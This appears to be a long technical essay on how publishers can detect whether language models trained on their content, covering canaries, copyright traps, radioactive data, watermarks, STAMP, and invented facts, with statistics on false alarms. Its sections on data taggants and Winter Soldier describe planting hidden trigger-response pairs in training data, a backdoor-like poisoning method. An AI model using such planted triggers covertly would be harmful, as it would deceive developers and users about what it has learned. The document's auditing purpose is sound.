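The simplest correction, known as Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 tests at or below 1%, the researcher should count only p-values of 0.00001 (0.01/1,000) or less as significant. This works even when the results are related, as they may be if two models share much of their training data.

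The corrected threshold is then 1 in 100,000, so the researcher needs at least 99,999 alternatives per test, because the smallest possible p-value with M alternatives is 1/(M + 1). With 9,999 alternatives, even a canary that scores better than all of them has a p-value of 0.0001 and fails. A Z-score of −4 would not be enough either, because a score that low or lower has a probability of about 1 in 32,000 on a perfect bell curve.

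Using b/M can be worse across many tests than in a single test, because a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. Phipson and Smyth describe a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random comparisons each. Even if none of the genes has an effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero, and the study will report them as discoveries. Similarly, a researcher who runs 1,000 canary tests on innocent developers, with 999 alternatives each, should expect about one p-value of zero.

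A strict threshold makes real training use harder to detect, so running fewer tests helps. If the researcher only wants to know whether each model used any of the 50 sites, one pooled test per model is enough. With 20 tests instead of 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.0005, and 1,999 alternatives suffice.

The researcher can also plant two independent canaries on each site, one to find promising cases and the other to confirm them. If 10 cases remain after the first round, the researcher can apply the correction to those 10 alone, which gives a threshold of 0.001 and requires only 999 alternatives. But the researcher must not look at the second canary's scores until the first round is over.

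*ProxyGuard* (2026), which concerns a different kind of data audit, uses a simulation to show why the confirmation needs fresh evidence. In each of 5,000 trials, the simulated auditor picked the most promising of 20 candidates, all of them invalid. Retesting that candidate on the same data led to a wrong approval in 43.5% of trials, compared with 3.1% on fresh data. Correcting for all 20 candidates with Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni's, brought the rate down to 2.4%.

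The correction depends on knowing how many tests took place. If 1,000 publishers each test one model at the 1% level and only those with positive results go public, about 10 false accusations could appear, each with a seemingly sound p-value of 0.01 or less. This could happen even if every publisher followed the rules. A public register of planned tests would reveal the other 990 tests if publishers had to register before seeing their results.

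## How many copies must a model see?

The random draw limits false alarms, but the test can detect training only if the model has learned the published string. Banaei and colleagues found that a model learns very little from a single copy, so owners want it to train on many. In published results, the number needed ranges from a dozen to more than a thousand, depending on the model, the rest of its training data and the canary.

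### Traps in 7,500 books

Mapmakers used to include fake streets, and dictionary publishers fake words, to catch people copying their work. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tried the same with books in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024). They added their own texts to the training data of CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.3 billion weights that a partner team was training on 3 trillion tokens.

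The researchers took 7,500 out-of-copyright books and gave each its own trap, a passage of 25, 50 or 100 tokens. They generated most of the traps with another model, LLaMA-2 7B, and inserted each trap at random places in its book 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. CroissantLLM was trained on this material twice, so it saw each trap twice as many times as it was inserted. For comparison, the researchers generated more traps in the same way and kept them out of the training data.

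Books without traps were practically undetectable. Two existing membership tests had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52 on them. For the traps, the best score overall was the loss under CroissantLLM divided by the loss under LLaMA-2, which gave these AUCs:

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
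| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Each figure compares 500 traps from the training data with 500 others, so chance could easily move it by 0.03 or 0.04. At 100 copies, the results for the two shorter lengths are therefore indistinguishable from guessing. The 100-token traps show a signal at 100 copies, but it is far too weak to support an accusation about a single book. For traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose steadily during training and was still rising at the end.

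The researchers tested whether the model failed to memorize the traps because they were unrelated to the surrounding book. In some books, instead of inserting a trap, they repeated one of the book's own passages 100 times. The AUC for 50-token passages was 0.492, no better than chance, which rules out that explanation.

Traps made of strange text worked better than traps made of ordinary text. The researchers measured strangeness by perplexity, a number calculated from the loss. A perplexity of 100 means that a model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. The traps with the lowest perplexity read like normal web text, and one of them is an advertisement for a defence lawyer in Florida. One of the traps with the highest perplexity begins "Founded over seventieth FAR FAR and then over the year". Among 100-token traps with 1,000 copies,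 the AUC was about 0.65 for those with the lowest perplexity and about 0.8 for those with the highest.

Showing the model the 100 tokens that preceded the trap in the book raised the AUC for 50-token traps with 1,000 copies from 0.627 to 0.685, but did not help with the longest traps. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 32, which reduces the memory a model needs, lowered the best AUC only from 0.748 to 0.697.

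Few authors could use this method as it stands. The average book in the collection has about 98,000 tokens, so 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap would double its length. A website has more room for copies because it can hide them from readers. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a crawler like Common Crawl's collected it.

### One mark on many documents

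Each of those books had its own trap, but Wei and colleagues put the same mark on many documents. They trained small models, typically with 70 million weights, on 100 million tokens, and varied the design of the mark.

Marking more documents lowers the model's loss on the real string, but the loss cannot fall below zero, and beyond about 200 documents it had little further to fall. Lengthening the string makes the alternatives' losses more alike, because each loss is an average over more tokens. If the tokens' losses were independent, making the string four times as long would halve the spread. An owner who has already marked a few hundred documents may therefore gain more from using a longer string than from marking more documents.

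Lookalike letters were weaker. The strongest version draws a separate pattern for each distinct word, and 256 documents contained about 118,000 distinct words, so the mark is far more random. It was still only about as easy to detect as a random string of 20 characters.

Lookalike marks also interfere with each other. The researchers simulated several rights holders who each marked 256 documents with their own secret pattern, and the marks became harder to detect as more rights holders joined in. This happens because many words have few possible spellings. For example, only two letters in "have" have lookalikes on the researchers' list, so the word can be spelled four ways. Once enough publishers use the method, the model will have seen most of the spellings of many words, and the real pattern no longer stands out from the alternatives. Random strings did not have this problem, because there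 are so many possible strings that learning a few hardly affects the rest. This is a strong argument for using random strings in a tool that thousands of sites might adopt.

The researchers then held the number of documents marked with an 80-character string at 256 and added more unmarked training data. As the data grew, a model with 70 million weights learned the string less and less well, while the loss on the string hardly changed for a model with 410 million weights. When the model and the data both grew about sixfold, the string remained easy to detect.

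### Hashes in BLOOM's training data

Wei and colleagues looked for strings that could serve as accidental canaries, so that they could study a much larger model without training one. They chose BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion weights and mostly public training data. That data includes the programming questions on Stack Exchange, where people often paste SHA-256 codes and other hashes. Because a hash looks almost random, the team could compare BLOOM's loss on a real one with its loss on random strings of the same format.

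Detection became reliable above about 90 occurrences, though longer hashes could be detected from fewer copies. One SHA-512 hash, which has 128 characters, occurred only 12 times, but the model's loss on it was about 10 standard deviations below the average for its alternatives. MD5 hashes, which have 32 characters, gave strong results only above 100 occurrences. Two SHA-512 hashes gave weak results despite many occurrences. Their copies turned out to be packed into the same document, so they appeared in few separate training steps.

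"Reliable" here means only a Z-score of −2 or lower, which is too lenient for a site that wants to test 20 models. The figure of 90 is also a rough estimate from a limited number of hashes that were not distributed at random.

### Weak traps and strong canaries

1,000 copies of a trap gave an AUC of only 0.75 in CroissantLLM, while 12 copies of a hash gave a nearly certain result in BLOOM. BLOOM has about 135 times as many weights and trained on about an eighth as much text, which probably explains much of the difference. The AUC and the hash result also measure different things.

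The AUC compares different traps with each other, and some are much easier to predict than others to begin with. The rank test compares one string only with alternatives from the same draw, which are all about equally hard. Suppose training lowers the loss on a mark by 0.4. If the alternatives' losses have a standard deviation of 0.1, the real string is four standard deviations below average, which is strong evidence of training. If the losses on untrained traps have a standard deviation of 0.4, the same improvement moves a trap by only one standard deviation, and the AUC is 0.76. The model has learned the mark equally well in both cases. (Dividing by the loss under a reference model removes some of the variation between traps, but not all.)

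Weak evidence from separate traps can also be combined. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.748 means that training shifted the average trap's score by a little less than one standard deviation. A publisher with independent traps in 25 books could average their scores, which would cut the random variation to a fifth. The average would then be nearly five standard deviations from what chance predicts, a result that chance alone would produce roughly one time in a million. So a method that is no use to an author with one book could work for a publisher with a modest catalogue, if it could fit in all the copies of each trap.

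Where the copies appear probably matters too. CroissantLLM trained on chunks of 2,048 tokens. An average book with 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap would fill about 97 chunks, with about ten copies in each. After the first copy in a chunk, the model can predict the others by repeating it, so it may learn little from them. If so, 1,000 copies in one book might have an effect closer to that of 100 copies on separate pages, which would be consistent with the two weak hashes in BLOOM.

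### Why 90 copies is not a forecast

BLOOM's training corpus had 341 billion tokens, so 90 occurrences amount to one per 3.8 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A canary would need about 3,960 copies to be equally frequent in that corpus.

This calculation gives a sense of scale, but it assumes that only frequency matters. A version of BLOOM with 7 billion weights, trained on the same corpus, memorized only the most repeated hashes. The CroissantLLM traps also suggest that frequency is not the only factor. With both passes counted, the most repeated traps occurred once in every 1.5 billion tokens, more than twice as often as a hash with 90 occurrences in BLOOM's data, but they were still hard to detect.

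The true number for a current model could be higher or lower than 3,960. Larger models memorize more from fewer copies, which would lower the number. However, BLOOM was trained on unusually little data for its size, about two tokens per weight. CroissantLLM had about 2,300 tokens per weight, and the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights had about 1,900. A small model trained on that much text per weight may well need more than 3,960 copies. A publisher with a choice of several models trained on the same data should start with the largest.

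### Newer experiments

All these results date from 2024. The best controlled evidence since then comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as the data-watermark experiments. The team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They randomly chose how many copies of each test passage to insert, from 0 to 256, and never put more than one insertion in a training sequence. They also trained matching models without the insertions.

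The inserted texts included passages from little-read books and biographies of invented people. The biographies are closer to canaries, because each contains a random birth date, email address and identification code. With 500 billion tokens of training data, a test using only the loss had these AUCs:

| Copies | Books, 1B model | Books, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
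| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the book passages, the test worked as well on the larger model with 16 copies as it did on the smaller one with 64. For the larger model, going from 4 copies to 64 took the test from little better than guessing to almost perfect. These results are AUCs for single texts, so a rank test with a long random string might need fewer copies.

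As in the earlier work, more training data reduced memorization. Models trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorized less from a given number of copies than models trained on 100 billion.

The Hubble team also varied when the copies appeared, using models with 1 billion weights. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. When they all came in the last quarter, it remembered them better than when they were spread throughout. Publishers can't control the timing, and developers usually shuffle pre-training data. But if a developer saves a site's pages for a late stage of training, the site may be easier to detect than if the same number of copies had been spread throughout.

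Model size has an even larger effect on word-for-word recall. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained three models on 83 billion tokens that included book excerpts repeated up to 128 times. They then prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. The model with 8 billion weights reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of the 500 excerpts repeated 128 times. The model with 3 billion weights did so for three, and the one with 1 billion for none. Reciting 8,000 tokens is far harder than ranking a canary above its alternatives, so these counts are little help in estimating how many copies a canary needs.

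### Canaries that are easy to memorize

An owner can also make each copy more effective by using rare tokens. In their small models, Wei and colleagues found that strings of rare tokens were easier to detect than strings of common ones.

Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, studied this in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Most of their canaries were a single token at the end of an ordinary text. With randomly chosen tokens and a 1% false positive rate, they detected 4.2% of the canaries in one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Choosing tokens that rarely follow the token before them raised this to 19.2%. Using new tokens added to the model's vocabulary raised it to 49.6%, but only the developer can add them.

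The gains varied a lot. In Llama-3.2-1B, random tokens already reached 44.2%, unlikely pairs reached 52.4%, and new tokens did worse than either. Training in these tests counted only the model's predictions of the canary. When it counted every token in the text, as pre-training does, the Qwen model's rates fell to 0.8% for random tokens and 10.0% for unlikely pairs. A simpler change, using eight random tokens instead of one, raised detection in the smallest GPT-2 model from 4.4% to 24.8%.

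Completely random canaries may not be ideal, however. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights, on emails from the energy company Enron, with 60-token canaries inserted up to 30 times each. Some canaries were purely random tokens, and others came from a language model set to a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. With fewer than 30 copies, the high-temperature canaries were easier to detect than the random ones. The best of them look almost like gibberish, but each token still depends a little on those before it.

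This is compatible with the finding that strange traps work best, since even the strangest traps in the books were much closer to normal language than random tokens are. A publisher could generate canaries this way and keep the known error rate, as long as it drew the alternatives from the same model with the same settings. It is unclear whether the advantage would hold in pre-training. Mitchell and colleagues inserted ten copies of each canary, which together replaced 6.4% of the training data, a larger share than any website could realistically supply.

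A canary's position on the page might also matter. Xu and colleagues found that their models reproduced a text best when prompted with its opening words, and much less well when the prompt began even slightly later. If canary tests have the same weakness, a string would work better near the top of a page than at the end, where the strings were in the data-watermark experiments.

### How close this comes to frontier models

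Of these experiments, the one closest in scale to a leading commercial model is hard to interpret. *Apertus* (2025) trained open models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on more than 12 trillion tokens, and inserted book excerpts between 1 and 128 times. When prompted with the start of an excerpt, neither model produced a continuation that resembled the original any more than unrelated text would. But both models were trained with a technique from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) that is designed to prevent recitation. It leaves some tokens out of the loss, so that the model never learns a whole passage. A test based on log-probabilities might still have detected the tokens that remained in the loss.

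In *Apertus*, excerpts from the first 9 trillion training tokens seem to have left a stronger trace than those from the next 3 trillion, which is the opposite of the pattern in the Hubble models.

Other work tests large models by further training finished ones. *Democratizing AI* (2025) did this with models of up to 405 billion weights. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, using 100 documents for each mark. A canary makes up a far larger share of the data used for this further training than it would of a pre-training corpus. Experiments that involve pre-training can still be small. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 1.7 billion weights and at most 10 billion tokens.

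BLOOM therefore remains the largest pre-trained model in which these researchers have tested for random strings, and it was trained on a small fraction of the text that later models use. A publisher planting a canary today has to choose how many copies to plant without knowing how many the next model will need. A newspaper could reasonably aim for several thousand by adding one long random string to its page template, which would put a copy in every article. However, developers may strip out or deduplicate text that repeats on every page.

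## What is radioactive data?

Radioactive data is a work marked throughout by slight changes to many images or sentences, all following one secret pattern. A canary, by contrast, works only if the model memorizes one particular string, so its owner may need thousands of identical copies, which are easy to strip out. Radioactive data is named after the radioactive tracers that doctors use to follow a substance through the body.

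### Tilting an image classifier

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues developed the method in *Radioactive data* (2020) for image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "teapot" or "spaniel". A classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features. The small classifier ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. For each class, the classifier has an arrow in this space, made up of trained weights, and it chooses the class whose arrow best matches the image's features.

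To mark a collection, the owner picks a random direction in this space for each class and keeps it secret. They then use their own classifier to adjust the pixels of some images in the class until the images' features shift along the secret direction. They limit how far each pixel can change so that the images look the same to people. If a developer trains a classifier on these images, its arrow for that class will point slightly more towards the secret direction, because that direction has become a small clue to the class.

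The owner tests for this by measuring the cosine of the angle between the arrow and the secret direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. A cosine of 0.1 or more happens by chance about 1% of the time, and one of 0.2 or more happens less than once in 100,000 times. As in the rank test, the p-value is valid because the owner drew the secret direction at random, so an arrow trained without the marked images is no more likely to point towards it than towards any other direction.

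The experiments used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. The test computes a p-value for each class and combines them with a standard formula called Fisher's method, so tilts too slight to notice in any one class can together provide strong evidence.

A classifier trained from scratch also arranges its features differently from the owner's. To compare the two, the tester runs the same unmarked images through both and calculates the linear map that best converts one set of features into the other.

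With 1% of the images marked, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave a p-value of about 0.0001, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. The marks were made with another ResNet-18 but were also detectable in different architectures. The p-value was about 1 in 8 million for ResNet-50 and 4 in a million for DenseNet-121. For VGG-16 it was 0.007, and 2% of the images had to be marked before it fell below 0.0001. Detection also depends on how the developer trains the model. When training used only the centre of each image instead of random crops, the p-value for ResNet-18 at 1% was about 0.2, which is not evidence that the model was trained on marked images.

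This test needs the suspect model's weights. A tester who can only measure the model's loss can check whether it is lower on marked images than on unmarked ones, but this worked only when about 20% of the training images were marked. A tester who can see the probability of every class can train a copy of the model on those probabilities and examine the copy's weights. For ResNet-18, this gave a p-value below 0.001 with only 2% of the images marked. Even 1% of a modern training set is a lot for one owner to supply.

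### A preference for green tokens

The text version of radioactive data changes the choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust. It uses a technique that *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced for identifying AI-written text. Before the model writes each token, its software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a random part of the vocabulary, called the "green" tokens, and makes them more likely to appear. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. One sample passage contained 28, compared with about 9 expected if a person had written it.

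Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the same green tokens. They had Llama-2-chat write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1, on them in three passes. Both models had 7 billion weights. They varied the share of watermarked examples from 0 to 100%.

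Counting green tokens in the new model's ordinary answers works poorly, because the preference exists only after sequences of words that were in the watermarked training text. A tester who can see the model's predictions can instead feed it watermarked text and check whether its top prediction at each position is green. In this experiment a quarter of the vocabulary was green at any point, so a model that wasn't trained on watermarked text should predict a green token 25% of the time. The team scored 225,000 tokens. With that many tokens, even a rate of 25.5% would be more than five standard deviations above chance.

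The results depended on the marked share, on access to the model, and on whether the tester had the text used in training or only similar text from the same watermarked model:

| | Tester has the training text | Tester has only similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Can see the model's predictions | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Can see only its answers | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

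A publisher would normally be in the first column, since it knows what it published. Testing from answers alone took roughly 10,000 queries.

The test can also give false positives. After the words "the other", the token "hand" is either green or not throughout the text, so 500 appearances of the phrase provide only one piece of evidence. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another problem: a model may repeat green words simply because they are in its prompt. When Sander and colleagues tested answers from models with no watermarked training data, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰, even though they counted each sequence only once. It rose to 0.42, close to the expected 0.5, once they also skipped every token that came after a sequence already in the prompt.

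Much of the later research is for AI companies that want to know whether someone trained on their models' output. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that a watermark in a teacher model's reasoning passed to a smaller model trained on that reasoning. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a model picked up a mark from the scores another model gave its answers, without training on any marked text.

Watermarks in AI-generated images carry over less reliably to models trained on those images. Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) found in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* that existing watermarks for diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise, did not carry over to new models. Compressing the images during training erased the watermark, or the noise added during training drowned it out. The team designed a watermark that does carry over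 for autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text.

### Green tokens in pre-training

A publisher that wants to use green tokens can have a language model rewrite its articles with the watermark switched on. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this on 1,500 documents about invented events. They rewrote half with one watermark key and half with another, then mixed them into the roughly 10 billion tokens used to train their model.

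The mark was undetectable when the model trained on one half of the documents once, which was about 500,000 tokens or 0.005% of its training data. In models trained from scratch, the mark became clearly detectable after eight passes. After 16, the real key outscored a million random ones, and the marked text made up about 0.077% of the training data. In a 15-trillion-token corpus, the same share would be more than 11 billion tokens, far more than most publishers own. Larger models may need a smaller share, but nobody has shown how much smaller.

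In the same experiment, one of the two keys scored higher even if the model had never seen the watermark. This happened when the team continued training an existing model instead of starting from scratch. Ranking the real key among random ones still gives the right false positive rate on average across all the keys the owner might have drawn. But an owner who draws a high-scoring key has a greater risk of a false alarm every time they use it.

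Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest trying keys on clean models first and keeping only the keys that score normally. Although choosing a canary by hand can increase the risk of false alarms, rejecting high-scoring keys should reduce it, provided the suspect model behaves like the clean ones.

### STAMP: publish one version and keep the rest

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) uses the same watermark but a different test. A language model rewrites each document several times, using a different watermark key each time. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. To test a suspect model, the owner measures its perplexity, or how poorly it predicts the text, on every version. If the model was trained on the published version, its perplexity should be lower on that version than on the private ones.

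For each document, the test subtracts the average perplexity of the private versions from the perplexity of the published version. A paired t-test, which compares the average difference with how much the differences vary, then gives a p-value for the whole collection. Comparing versions of the same document removes most of the variation that arises because some documents are harder to predict than others.

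The team rewrote 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, the standard exams for language models, and mixed the published versions into 6.7 billion tokens of web text. They then continued training Pythia 1B on this mixture, so that it saw each question only once. The last column shows the results when the rewriting model did not use a watermark:

| Benchmark | Tokens | p-value | p-value without watermark |
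|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 34,609 | 0.00012 | 0.02 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36,863 | 0.00028 | 0.0051 |
| MMLU | 42,548 | 0.0007 | 0.02 |
| GSM8K | 61,132 | 0.0000066 | 0.0014 |

In a second experiment, with 3.3 billion tokens of other text, the p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹² for 500 abstracts of research papers and 0.0024 for 44 posts from the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*.

STAMP detected about 35,000 tokens seen once, while the green-token test missed 500,000 seen once in a corpus of similar size. This is probably because STAMP tests whether the model has memorized particular wordings, while the green-token test looks only for the general preference those wordings leave behind. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment, tests based on loss also detected a single pass almost perfectly, but they relied on comparisons with clean models or text known to be unseen. STAMP's evidence weakened as its team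 added more web text, though the decline slowed after 4 billion tokens. The team didn't test STAMP on a model trained from scratch.

### Was the published version a fair draw?

Rastogi and colleagues chose the published version at random, but made only one draw for each benchmark. With five private versions, the published one is one of six, so a rank test on that draw could not give a p-value below 1/6. The much smaller p-values come from treating the 1,000 questions as separate comparisons. If one key happens to produce wording that is easier for language models, all 1,000 comparisons will tend to favour that key's version, and the t-test may give a small p-value even if the model was never trained on it.

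Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, measured how often STAMP gives false alarms. They made their own rewrites, drew 1,000 random combinations of keys, and ran STAMP on models that had not trained on any of the texts. On MMLU questions, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% gave a false alarm for up to 15.8% of the combinations. The original method also limits the most extreme 5% of the differences, which made false alarms more common. With that step, the false positive rate was too high for every model and dataset they tried.

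The results for Pythia are still good evidence that STAMP can detect training. Before the extra training, the same model had p-values between 0.31 and 0.54 on the same four benchmarks, so the chosen keys had no strong advantage then. But an outsider testing a commercial model rarely has an earlier version to check.

Making a separate draw for each document and pooling the ranks, as *RepoMark* does for code files, would solve the problem. This would be a small change to STAMP, which already allows different keys for different documents.

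Even then, readers can see and quote the published wording. Rastogi and colleagues argue that publication would affect the private versions as much as the published one because they all mean the same thing. That may be true of summaries and discussions, but quotations and syndicated copies repeat the exact words of only the published version, so the problem with syndicated news stories remains.

### Secret questions with secret answers

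Another group of methods teaches the model a response that appears nowhere in the marked data. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) starts with secret pictures of random noise, each with a random label. It then alters ordinary training images so that training on them changes a model's weights in nearly the same way as training on the secret pictures would. To test a classifier, the data's owner shows it the secret pictures and checks whether their labels are among its ten most likely answers.

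ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so a clean classifier has a 1% chance of passing on each picture. When the team altered 0.1% of ImageNet's images, classifiers passed on 87.5% of the ten secret pictures on average. A classifier that passed on nine would have a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷. The team had drawn 20 pictures and kept the ten that worked best, so the selection was not fully random. Multiplying the p-value by 184,756, the number of ways to choose ten pictures out of 20, corrects for this and still gives only about 2 in a trillion.

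The method works much less well when the owner guesses wrong about the developer's model. When the owner and developer used different architecture families and different ways of varying the training images, the combined p-values from four training runs were between about 0.002 and 0.08.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to the pre-training of language models. The secret is a prompt of random tokens followed by a random answer. The owner plants crafted passages that teach the model this answer without containing the whole secret. In a model with 1.4 billion weights trained on 10 billion tokens, these passages made up less than 0.005% of the data (at most 500,000 tokens). With four secrets, each with a five-token answer, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The tester needs only the model's 20 most likely tokens at each position. For a model that wasn't trained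 on the passages, the chance that this list includes a given secret token is about 1 in 2,500.

To make the passages, however, the owner has to train a language model and know which tokenizer the developer will use. The passages are also gibberish (one includes the words "15 fulfil accepting instincts"), and a standard quality filter rejected all of them. In the team's comparison, the model learned the secret more effectively when it was put directly into the training data. The indirect method keeps a developer from finding the secret by searching its data, but this is little help if a filter removes the passages. A publisher would probably do better with an ordinary canary.

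### What the author has to give up

Making images radioactive reduces their quality only slightly. Engineers measure how closely an altered image matches the original in decibels, with higher values meaning a closer match. The radioactive images scored 42, and data taggants scored about 28. Bouaziz and colleagues consider their taggants reasonably well hidden, although some are visible as a faint pattern like film grain. Sablayrolles and colleagues exaggerated their radioactive marks to 28 decibels as an example of an obvious change, but the two kinds of pattern are different and may not be equally visible. The artist also needs a trained classifier and enough computing power to adjust the images.

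Writers give up much more when their text is rewritten. When Rastogi and colleagues showed researchers 40 rewritten abstracts of their own papers, the researchers preferred the new version of four, accepted 24 as they were, and wanted minor changes to 11 and major changes to one. Rewriting may be tolerable for exam questions or product descriptions, but few novelists would let a language model reword a book, and a newspaper cannot reword quotations.

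Rewriting can also change the meaning. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) gives several watermarked versions of a physics question about what affects an object's acceleration, and says that the rewriting did not affect the question's quality. But one version is about "the rate at which its acceleration changes over time", which is a different physical quantity.

Smaller edits preserve more of the text. Huang and colleagues change a few words in each question so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often, for example by replacing "activity" with "action by people on the planet". On MMLU, their edited questions shared 41% of three-word sequences with the originals, compared with 12% after a full green-token rewrite. They have tested this only in fine-tuning.

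Text with lookalike letters looks the same to readers, but machines process it less accurately. The small model Gemma-2 2B scored 52.7% on the original TriviaQA questions and 51.9% on STAMP's rewrites, but only 23.6% when the questions contained lookalike letters. Search engines and screen readers could also misread such text.

A random string in a web page's hidden code is the least intrusive mark for the author, because it leaves every word of the article unchanged. It is also the easiest to remove, since a developer that keeps only the visible text will delete it without looking for it.

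## What can be tested through a chat window alone?

A random string in a page's hidden code is also hard to test for without log-probabilities. A tester with chat-only access learns nothing unless the model has memorized the string well enough to recite it.

### What the developers' interfaces return

Developers also sell access through an API, an interface that lets other software send prompts to the model. Some APIs have returned log-probabilities, but several of the newest models don't provide them. According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, programmers can request log-probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which makes it answer without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but their training data may differ from Astra's, and any that are smaller than Astra have probably memorized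 less.

Google has also withdrawn access to log-probabilities, which it introduced for Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users later complained in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that the feature had stopped working overnight. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug, and was told that the Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is deliberate.

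Where log-probabilities are still available, they cover only the tokens the model writes and the most likely alternatives at each step. A tester can supply the start of a canary and check whether the canary's next token is among those alternatives. But if training has raised that token's probability from one in a million to one in 500,000, it won't be among them.

Some methods can test for unmarked collections using only the model's answers, and a regulator may be able to demand fuller access to the model. A publisher that can use neither option needs a mark that shows up in what the model writes.

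### Invented facts

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, use facts about something that doesn't exist. They choose a category, such as food, and have a language model make up a name for something in it, such as "Heritage Pie". The model also lists plausible values for several of its attributes, and they pick one value for each at random. In their main example, the pie comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. A second model then writes many different documents about it.

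To find out how many documents this takes, the team trained models with 160 million weights from scratch on 100 million tokens. They compared each model's loss on the true description with its loss on 1,000 descriptions with other, randomly chosen values. With 256 documents, the difference was significant at the 5% level for every document length they tried, from 100 to 500 words. Descriptions with more attributes were easier to detect. Varied documents left a weaker trace than exact copies, though the gap narrowed with more documents.

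The same number of documents had less effect in a billion tokens of training data than in 100 million. The figure of 256 is therefore no better than the 90 copies in BLOOM for predicting results in a commercial model.

Cui and colleagues then further trained two finished models, OLMo-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus 1,000 long documents about the pie. Fine-tuning both models on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, moved the Z-score of the true description from −5.7 to −4.6 for OLMo and from −5.2 to −4.8 for Llama, so most of the trace survived.

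Finally, they asked the models each question about the pie 100 times and counted the answers that contained the right word. On average, OLMo was right 76.5% of the time and Llama 69.3%.

The team reports Z-scores of about 15 for these results, which would give a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰ on a bell curve. The draw can't support a p-value that small. An earlier version of the paper includes prompts for 50 candidates per attribute, which makes 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible pies, so the smallest valid p-value is 1 in 6.25 million. Asking a question 100 times measures how consistently the model answers, but doesn't add randomness to the draw.

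Even so, a few questions can provide strong evidence without log-probabilities or a comparison model. The tester takes the model's most common answer to each of the four questions. If the model has never read about the pie, each answer has at most a 1 in 50 chance of matching the draw, however the model guesses. It would get at least two right about 1 time in 430, and at least three right about 1 time in 32,000.

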